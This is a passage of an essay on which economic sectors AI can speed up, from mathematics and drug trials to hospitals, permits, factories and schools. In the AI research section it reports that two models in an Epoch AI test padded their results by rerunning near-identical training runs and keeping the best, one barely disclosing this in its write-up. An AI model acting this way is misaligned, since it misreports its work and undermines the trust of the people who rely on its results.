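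The model is too pessimistic about most real contests. Courts limit the length of filings, and extra research eventually stops helping, so some of the savings would reach the companies. Stronger arguments on both sides can also lead to fairer judgments. People learn from advertising about products they didn't know existed, and a good advertisement can increase total sales as well as take sales from a rival. But the model shows why a productivity trial in these fields could mislead. Lawyers with AI could beat lawyers without it by a wide margin, yet giving it to every lawyer could leave the results of most cases unchanged.

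AI can also make writing less informative by reducing the effort it takes. A tailored cover letter used to show employers that an applicant was interested in the job, because writing one took time. Siddiq and Zhang cite research on an AI cover-letter tool in an online labour market. Applicants tailored their letters more, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of whether they heard back. Another study they cite found that AI made letters from experts and non-experts look more alike, which made it harder for employers to pick the better candidates.

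## Research as a sector limited by ideas, experiments or both

Research is harder to classify than software or law because part of it happens at a computer and part in a laboratory or hospital. Its two main inputs are thinking and experiments. Thinking covers reading, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and interpreting results. Experiments need cells, patients, telescopes or, in AI research, large numbers of computer chips.

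Fields split their budgets between thinking and experiments in very different proportions. If thinking becomes free, the gain depends on its share of the budget, as it does for coding in a software company. A field that spends the savings on more projects of the same kind can do ten times as many if thinking was 90% of its budget, but only a third more if it was 25%. This assumes that each project needs as many experiments as before, though better thinking might change that.

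Company accounts don't separate spending on ideas from spending on experiments. According to *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science, companies carried out $692 billion of research in the United States in 2022, and 64% of that was spent on staff pay, benefits and company shares. But the staff include technicians who run experiments, so the share spent on digital work must be lower.

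### Mathematics

Mathematics is the field where thinking is most likely to be the bottleneck, because mathematicians need almost no equipment and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The average over those 34 years was less than one a year, so the recent pace, equivalent to 64 a year, is at least 68 times the earlier average.

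Much of the work of research is now very cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. The paper estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, including them raises the cost of each success to between about $1,000 and $11,000, excluding the cost of developing the model. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

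Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI is just good at finding counterexamples, which can be found by searching through many candidates.

The count has other limits. Mentions measure how famous a problem is, not how difficult or useful it is. AI companies have good reason to attempt famous problems first, so the top 100 may exaggerate the speed-up across mathematics. The pace also can't last, because the remaining 68 problems would run out in about a year. Still, these problems had been unsolved for a long time, and no new equipment arrived in 2026 that could explain the change, so this is unusually clear evidence that knowledge work was the bottleneck.

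The bottleneck now seems to be moving to human understanding. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's internal models. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the AI's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. A computer can confirm that the proof is correct much faster than people can learn anything from it.

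A proof has no practical value for the economy until someone finds a use for it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but expected some to follow once people or AI systems understood and applied the ideas.

### Drug development

Drug development is very different. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The last column includes money spent on candidates that failed, and all costs are in 2008 dollars.

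| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Cost per candidate | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | $1m | $24m |
| Select promising ones | 1.5 | 75% | $2.5m | $49m |
| Improve them | 2.0 | 85% | $10m | $146m |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% | $5m | $62m |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 54% | $15m | $128m |
| Phase II trial, for signs that it works | 2.5 | 34% | $40m | $185m |
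| Phase III trial, to confirm that it works | 2.5 | 70% | $150m | $235m |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | $40m | $44m |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | | $873m |

The three phases of trials take up 63% of the money. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) later estimated the total at about $1.4 billion, 69% of it for the clinical stage.

If AI made the first three stages instant and free and nothing else changed, development would take 9 years instead of 13.5. The cost per approved drug would fall by a quarter, from $873 million to $654 million. A company could develop a third more drugs if it spent the savings on more trials, but if it ran the same number of trials, it would get no more drugs per year than before.

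The saving is larger if the calculation includes the cost of tying up money for years. Paul and colleagues put the total at $1.8 billion on this basis. Discovery's share rises to 38% because the money spent first is tied up longest, but later stages still account for most of the cost.

History also suggests that cheaper discovery isn't enough to produce more new drugs. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over part of that period, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Tougher regulation and competition from good existing drugs explain some of the decline, so it doesn't prove that better discovery tools were useless, but their huge improvement clearly did not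 bring a matching increase in drugs.

The example favours AI, because discovery itself requires laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes small proteins designed to bind to five disease-related targets. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional structures, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the proteins in its laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The number of successes per target ranged from one to 18, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

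*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist protein-design model. The targets only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 did much better at redesigning the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, where 128 of 182 designs bound. This task is easier because it starts from a molecule that already works.

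At a success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs to find one that binds. Generating a million more designs wouldn't change this, but doubling the success rate would halve the laboratory work. A protein that binds is still far from being a drug, because researchers have to find out whether it sticks to anything else, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. In an earlier account of its work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI said that testing protein models only on a computer is often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

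AI could do more for drug development if its candidates passed trials more often, but there is little evidence so far on whether they do. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted trials of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, well above the historical average of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average.

This pattern makes sense if AI is already good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but no better than people at working out which biological mechanism causes a disease. With only ten drugs, though, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. One encouraging result came in 2025 from rentosertib, a lung disease drug for which Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres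 in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. That trial had only 71 patients, split between four groups.

### AI research

AI research depends on experiments, even though it is done on computers. Someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train models to find out whether it works, which takes expensive chips.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do this kind of research alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training, to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower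 training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. This works because results vary by chance. If a useless method scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, so a person had to check everything.

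More computing power would probably not have saved either project, so thinking seems to have been the limit here. But two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to have learned the human method from their training data and still didn't match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck.

This was a single invention, and AI companies describe much more automation in their own work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, and that Anthropic says Claude can do the incremental work between major shifts in approach. These claims are compatible with Epoch's result, because applying known methods is easier than inventing new ones. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test that gave five models 12 hours and powerful chips to attempt 25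 machine-learning research problems, and all of them fell short of the target. Such results may date quickly, because METR's staff report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Even if AI becomes a good researcher, a shortage of computing power could limit how much it speeds up progress. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI labs are already short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. On this view, a lab with enough chips for 100 experiments a week can't run more even if it has ten times as many ideas.

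The opposing view is that researchers can get more from the same chips. If half of those 100 experiments fail because of programming errors, an AI that caught the errors beforehand would double the number of useful results. Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models or stop hopeless runs early.

Historical data don't settle the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at four AI companies. In one version of their model it was well above 1, which means more researchers could make up for scarce computing power. In another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was close to zero. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. Researchers at the companies probably know much more about this than they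 have published.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself and set off runaway progress. In the simplest version of a loop this weak, each improvement leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so the whole series adds up to 11% to 25% more progress than the first improvement alone. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. The estimate dates from September 2026, and the loop gets stronger if AI takes over more of the research.

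Public records up to August 2026 showed that some digital fields were accelerating much more than others. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities. For example, 39 were found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the strength of a chess program and the speed of training a small language model, showed no clear acceleration. One possible reason is that people spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities. Another is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, in which case public records leave out the progress most relevant here.

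### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a general account of what would hold back a very intelligent AI. Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, and asks how much extra intelligence adds when other things stay fixed. The essay lists five limits:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
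- The need for data. Better reasoning can't make up for measurements that nobody has taken.
- Complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Constraints from people, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and unwillingness to change habits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

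Clinical trials run into the first, second and fourth of these. Yet Amodei expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that intelligence finds ways around most of these limits, given time. For example, researchers can design experiments in a dish that replace slower ones in animals, or build instruments that collect far more data. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that three of the essay's five main benefits come from research, and disagrees with this emphasis.

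If better-chosen experiments raised the Phase II success rate for drugs from 34% to 50%, the cost per approved drug would fall from $873 million to about $683 million, nearly as large a saving as if discovery cost nothing. Each approval would also require 5.8 candidates entering Phase I instead of 8.6, so the same number of Phase I trials would lead to 47% more approved drugs.

Some evidence suggests that information alone can improve a drug's odds of approval. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetic data linked their target to the disease. A company can check such data at a computer before it treats any patients, but collecting the data required blood or saliva samples from a great many people.

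More effective drugs also need smaller trials. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 800 patients in total, and one with twice the effect needs about 200.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every part of a trial. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug is designed. If a disease takes five years to get worse, showing that a drug slows it may also take years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei is probably right that AI could make drug research much more productive, but a tenfold speed-up within a decade would require large changes to how trials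 work as well as better drug candidates.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even in fields that need few experiments, each discovery may take more thinking than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) studied this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, using a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that America's research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth had, if anything, slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. In computer chips, doubling the number of transistors every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

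By their estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double that often just to keep growth steady. If AI raised research effort tenfold once and for all, growth would be ten times as fast at first, but the gain would be gone after about 43 years:

log₂(10) × 13 ≈ 43

It would probably fade sooner, because faster research would use up the easier discoveries more quickly. To keep growth high, the supply of AI researchers would have to go on growing, which is easier to imagine for software than for people. (In the growth model by Jones and Tonetti, weak links slow growth even when machines help to produce ideas.)

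Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as total research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which includes spending on laboratories and equipment. Doing ten times as much thinking with the same laboratories would therefore increase effort by much less than ten times on this measure, except in fields like mathematics that need little equipment.

Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) dispute that a shortage of ideas explains slower growth. They tracked the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, while firms' growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more without inventing more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, many more discoveries by AI might not raise growth much. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests other possible causes of the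 slowdown, including an ageing population and slower spread of good ideas from leading firms to the rest.

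## Sectors limited by physical work, licences and public decisions

Like drug trials, which have to wait for patients and biology, much of the ordinary economy depends on physical work, licences and public decisions. Health care, education, manufacturing, construction, public administration and utilities together employ about 46% of Americans at work. Official statistics don't measure how much of this work is digital, but they measure telework. The table uses 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* and includes professional services for comparison.

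| Sector | People at work | Share who teleworked | Share of hours teleworked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 22.7 million | 18% | 12.3% |
| Manufacturing | 14.8 million | 20% | 12.2% |
| Education | 13.4 million | 18% | 9.8% |
| Construction | 11.7 million | 10% | 5.5% |
| Public administration | 7.7 million | 22% | 13.0% |
| Utilities | 1.6 million | 26% | 15.0% |
| Professional and technical services | 14.1 million | 58% | 43.5% |

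Telework is an imperfect proxy for digital work because it leaves out computer work that people do on site. Health practitioners teleworked only 7.6% of their hours, although the doctors in Holmgren and colleagues' study spent the equivalent of most of a clinic day in electronic records. Telework figures also reflect employers' rules. Dingel and Neiman instead estimated the share of jobs that people could do from home, which was 83% in education and 19% in construction. Digital work is a small part of construction by either measure, but the two figures for education differ too much to give a clear estimate.

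### Diagnosis and the wait for treatment

Diagnosis is one of the most valuable kinds of digital work in medicine, and AI has become very good at it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO. Several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses before the system settles on one, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24.

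The benchmark comes from an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or AI asks questions and orders medical tests step by step, and each test has an estimated cost. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the new results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

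The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because generalists worked alone on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't show whether patients would recover faster. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study with similar findings, also published in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AI now seems able to match or beat many doctors at diagnosis when someone has already collected the information.

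Whether this gets more patients treated depends on what they are waiting for. In England, about 65% of waits for planned treatment are under 18 weeks, against a target of 92%. *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a projection by the Health Foundation, a think tank, that on current trends it will take 35 weeks to treat 92% of patients by the end of this Parliament. In Wales, 721,370 courses of treatment were waiting to start in September 2026, according to *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row* (Nation.Cymru, 2026). These were for about 563,500 people, since some patients need more than one.

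AI could shorten these lists or lengthen them. Most people on the English list are waiting for an outpatient appointment rather than a bed, and some of them mainly need a specialist's opinion. If AI gave family doctors a reliable, immediate opinion, those patients might never join the list. But the Health Foundation attributes part of the problem to a rise in referrals, mostly from family doctors. If AI detected more possible illnesses, referrals would rise further, and the extra patients who needed scans or operations would need the same machines and surgeons as everyone else.

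The shortage of hospital beds in England has little to do with diagnosis. On a typical day in 2024–25, patients who were well enough to leave occupied around 12,000 of roughly 100,000 general beds. Many were waiting for a care home place or help at home. AI can write the discharge letters that some patients are waiting for, but it can't provide the physical care that others need after they leave.

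Automating digital work helps most where a digital step is the bottleneck. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,033 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists normally read every scan. When AI selected the scans that needed a second reader, readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found at least as many cancers. A clinic short of radiologists could use the time saved to read more scans, until it ran short of scanners or of staff to do biopsies.

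Better reasoning can also save physical resources. Microsoft reports that a cheaper version of MAI-DxO was right on 81% of the hard cases, at less than half the estimated testing cost of the systems it was compared with. If this held in real hospitals, each scanner could serve more patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, which should help show whether the result holds.

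### The right to prescribe

Some patients need only a prescription from someone legally allowed to write one. Utah is testing whether AI can write prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend or adjust a rule for one product for a limited time, but the agency that regulates the industry has to agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle addictive substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic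 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it. That means the second doctor sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases:

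(97 − 91) / (100 − 91) ≈ 67%

Some of the disagreement was therefore between doctors, who often wanted more information before renewing. These figures are encouraging but not strong evidence of safety, because the sample was small and the data came from the reviewing doctors.

A second pilot, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, lets AI write first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of oversight:

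| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions | Doctors' reviews per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two doctors approve each one before the patient gets it | 2,000 |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | One doctor reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month | 100 |

The last column is simple multiplication and excludes the extra reviews of side effects and of cases the AI passes to a doctor. It shows why the final stage matters most for access. At first the system uses more of doctors' attention than an ordinary check by one doctor, but by the third stage the same number of reviews covers twenty times as many patients.

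To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious harm to any patient, and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but a pilot of this size can miss rare harms. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 200 has about an 8% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. That risk is tolerable for acne treatments, which makes acne a good first case, but much less tolerable for heart drugs or chemotherapy.

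Licensing limits the use of AI in medicine, but governments can relax that limit drug by drug. Collecting enough evidence to justify each step takes the most time. Even complete success in Utah would do little for patients who need someone to examine their abdomen or replace their hip.

### Health administration

In health care, billing, scheduling, insurance approvals and record-keeping are almost entirely digital. David Himmelstein, Terry Campbell and Steffie Woolhandler (2020) estimated that administration accounted for 34% of American health spending in 2017, compared with 17% in Canada. If AI halved American administrative spending, total health spending would fall by 17%, much more than AI could plausibly save by speeding up diagnosis.

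The Canadian figure suggests caution, because Canada did not achieve it with better software. American hospitals deal with many insurers, each with its own forms, prices and coverage rules, so much of the work comes from disputes over money. If a hospital uses AI to write more appeals and the insurer uses AI to reject them, the paperwork grows and the bill may barely change, as in the earlier model of a lawsuit. Savings are more certain for tasks with no opposing side, such as booking appointments.

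Doctors' notes are one of those tasks, and early trials found modest savings. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two AI tools that draft notes from recorded conversations, or to a control group that used neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other had no clear effect. A 10% cut would save about 14 minutes of the 2.3 hours of documentation that Holmgren and colleagues measured. The trial ended in early 2025, and newer tools may well do better.

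### Construction and electricity

Building a house or a power line involves three kinds of work: design and engineering, which are mostly digital; site labour and equipment; and permission to build or connect. Measured times show how much the slowest part varies:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Planning approval for housing in San Francisco | 523 days |
| Building permits in San Francisco after that approval | 605 days |
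| Building an American single-family house | 8 to 9 months |
| Federal environmental impact statement, 2010–2018 | 4.5 years |
| American power plant, from request for grid connection to operation | 5 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 2.5 years |

Getting permission to build housing in San Francisco takes about three years, according to a 2023 review by California's housing department, which found that the city was the slowest in the state. That is roughly twice as long as it takes to put up a typical apartment building. Elsewhere, the Census Bureau's Survey of Construction shows that building an ordinary house takes far longer than the wait between permit and first digging.

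Design rarely limits the building of ordinary houses. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, a category that includes architecture, engineering, permits and utility connection fees made up 7.6% of construction costs. Making design free could therefore cut those costs by a few per cent at most, unless it also saved materials or labour. Computer-aided design, which spread through the industry after the 1970s, did not replace much work on site. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023) found that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970.

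For electricity, the longest measured delay is the wait to connect to the grid. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) reports that projects with almost 2,600 gigawatts of capacity were waiting at the end of 2023, about twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants. Projects completed that year had typically taken five years from their connection request, compared with under two years for those completed in 2008.

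Part of this wait is spent on digital work. Before a plant connects, engineers run simulations to find out whether it would overload the grid and what upgrades it needs. In 2025, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, used software from Pearl Street to reproduce in about ten days a study that had taken nearly two years. If a project with a five-year wait saved the same amount of time, the plant could open after a little over three years.

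The remaining time would be harder to remove. Someone still has to build the upgrades, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. AI could also lengthen the queue by making applications cheaper to prepare. Developers already file speculative requests to find out what connecting would cost, which is partly why only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 had begun operating by the end of 2023. If applications become nearly free, grid operators will probably have to charge larger deposits to keep speculative projects out.

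New transmission lines show these limits most clearly. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. For most of that time, their difficulty was getting landowners, agencies and the military to accept a route, which faster engineering would not have solved.

### Manufacturing

Factories spend little on digital work directly. In the Census Bureau's surveys of manufacturers, payroll is about 12% of the value of what they sell, while materials are more than half. If pay were proportional to hours, teleworked hours would account for about 1.5% of sales:

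12% × 12.2% ≈ 1.5%

This figure is too low, because office staff earn more than average and many work on site. Even if correcting for both doubled it, it would be only about 6%. The calculation also leaves out the digital work in the materials and services that factories buy.

Extra output then has to come from using machines and materials better. Suppose a factory's machines stand idle for repairs 10% of the time, and AI that predicts breakdowns halves this. Output can rise by 5.6%, from 90% of capacity to 95%, with no new equipment. That is a large gain from a little information, but the factory can get it only once, and only if it has customers for the extra goods. In the Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity, a lack of orders has usually been the most common reason managers give for running below capacity.

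### Education

Free university courses have been online since the early 2010s, so teaching material stopped being scarce well before language models. But Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that only about 3% of participants in Harvard and MIT's online courses completed them in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. A lack of motivation seems to have limited learners more than a lack of lectures.

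Individual help, on the other hand, really is scarce, because a teacher with 30 pupils can't sit with each of them. Trials suggest that AI can supply some of it:

- Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another with a specially designed AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.
- Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) gave human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, pupils whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. For the weakest tutors the gain was nine points. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor per year.
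- Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students practice problems in mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

The Turkish result is the most useful for judging how much output AI could add. Finished homework is easy to produce, but it is useful only if the student learns from it, and learning takes the student's own effort. Harvard students are unusually willing to make that effort. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found large gains from six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot, but teachers ran those sessions and kept the students working.

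AI tutoring could raise learning considerably without much reducing the number of teachers, because schools also look after children while their parents work. Pay and benefits make up about 80% of American public schools' running costs. Unless parents and governments accept larger classes, even cheap AI tutoring adds to those costs instead of reducing them.

### Government backlogs

Many public services consist of reading documents and making a decision, so AI looks well suited to reducing their backlogs. American patent examiners, for example, spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, according to research by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Applicants typically wait more than two years for a final decision, and their applications spend nearly all of that time in a queue.

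Small gains in speed can greatly shorten queues like this. If an office has 800,000 applications waiting, close to the actual American backlog in 2025, and receives and decides 500,000 a year, the backlog never shrinks. If AI lets the same examiners decide 20% more, they clear an extra 100,000 a year and the queue is gone in eight years. If they decide 50% more, it takes just over three years.

This assumes that the number of applications stays the same, which is doubtful when AI makes them easier to write. The same tools also help people oppose applications. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to write objections to neighbours' building plans, and planning officers have to consider each one.

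The British Home Office tested AI on asylum claims. In results from 2025, a tool that summarised interviews saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, and another that searched policy documents saved 37. About 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use. The trial did not measure how long applicants waited. The number of cases waiting for a first decision fell from about 134,000 in mid-2023 to 79,000 in March 2025, mostly because the Home Office employed more caseworkers and changed its procedures. But much of the queue had moved to the appeal stage, where only a judge can decide. The number of asylum appeals waiting nearly doubled over the year to March 2025, to about 51,000.

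Honolulu's planning department had a similar experience when it used a software bot to check whether building permit plans were complete. The department said that the wait for this step fell from about six months to a few days, but the plans then had to wait for the staff who check them against the building code. The bot was much simpler than current AI, which can also do some of the code checking, so a future attempt could go better.

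Governments could let AI make the decisions as well, but they have good reasons to be careful. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Current AI is far more capable, but people who lose a benefit or a right to stay in a country will still want someone they can appeal to. A reasonable compromise is to let AI approve straightforward claims and leave refusals to officials. This would shorten the queue wherever most applications succeed, although fraudsters would soon learn to make their claims look straightforward.

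### Changing the rules and building robots

AI might also remove these limits indirectly, but for approvals, changing a rule often saves more time than complying with it faster. In 2025 California exempted most new housing in existing urban areas from its environmental review law. An exempt developer avoids the whole review, while using AI to draft it would save only the writing time. AI can help legislators see which rules cause delay, but voters and their representatives have to decide which protections to give up.

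Robots are the more direct way around a shortage of physical labour, and they are already common in settings designed for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, and Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses. Driverless taxis show that robots can also work in public places. Waymo's provided more than 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Waymo needs permission to operate, mainly from state governments.

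Robots that do varied work in places built for people had a much shorter record by then. The company Figure tested a humanoid robot at BMW's factory in South Carolina in 2025. Over about 11 months, it ran for some 1,250 hours, fewer than a full-time employee would work, and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. This was a single repetitive task, much more predictable than wiring an old house or turning a patient in bed.

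If software stops limiting the automation of physical work, the number of robots will limit it. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. If manufacturers made that many general-purpose robots a year, and each did the work of three people by running day and night, one year's production would replace about 1.6 million workers, equivalent to 1% of employed Americans. If production doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, enough to change construction and care work profoundly. Whether it can double that fast depends on the supply of motors, batteries and metals, and on how quickly manufacturers can build new factories and get permits and grid connections for them.

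## How much the whole economy could gain

Published estimates of what AI could do for the whole economy range from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to output hundreds of times larger than today's. They differ partly because some economists estimate what current AI will add in the next decade, while others ask how much output would rise if machines did all the work that people can do remotely.

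### Automating all remote work

Matthew Barnett's calculation for Epoch AI addresses the second question. It uses the constant-elasticity production function with two inputs, remote labour and non-remote labour, and makes three main assumptions:

- Remote tasks are 34% of all work.
- AI multiplies the amount of remote labour by 100 to 1,000. This would take tens of billions of digital workers running in data centres.
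- Half of the people who used to do remote work move to other tasks.

The last assumption raises the non-remote share of the human workforce from 66% to 83%. In Barnett's low case, σ is 0.5. The ceiling formula then gives 1.52 times the old output, and the extra workers raise that to:

1.52 × 0.83/0.66 ≈ 1.9

Whether AI multiplies remote labour by 100 or by 1,000 makes almost no difference here, because output is already close to its maximum at 100. Doubling the economy in a decade would take growth of about 7% a year.

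In the high case, σ is 10, so remote labour can replace other labour almost perfectly. If the two were perfect substitutes, a 100-fold increase in remote labour, which has a weight of 34%, would raise output about 34-fold. At σ = 10 the increase is slightly smaller. Barnett considers this case more likely and describes the result as more than tenfold growth, which would exceed 25% a year if it took a decade.

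The table applies Barnett's other assumptions to a wider range of σ and shows output as a multiple of its old level:

| σ | 100 times the remote labour | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 132 |
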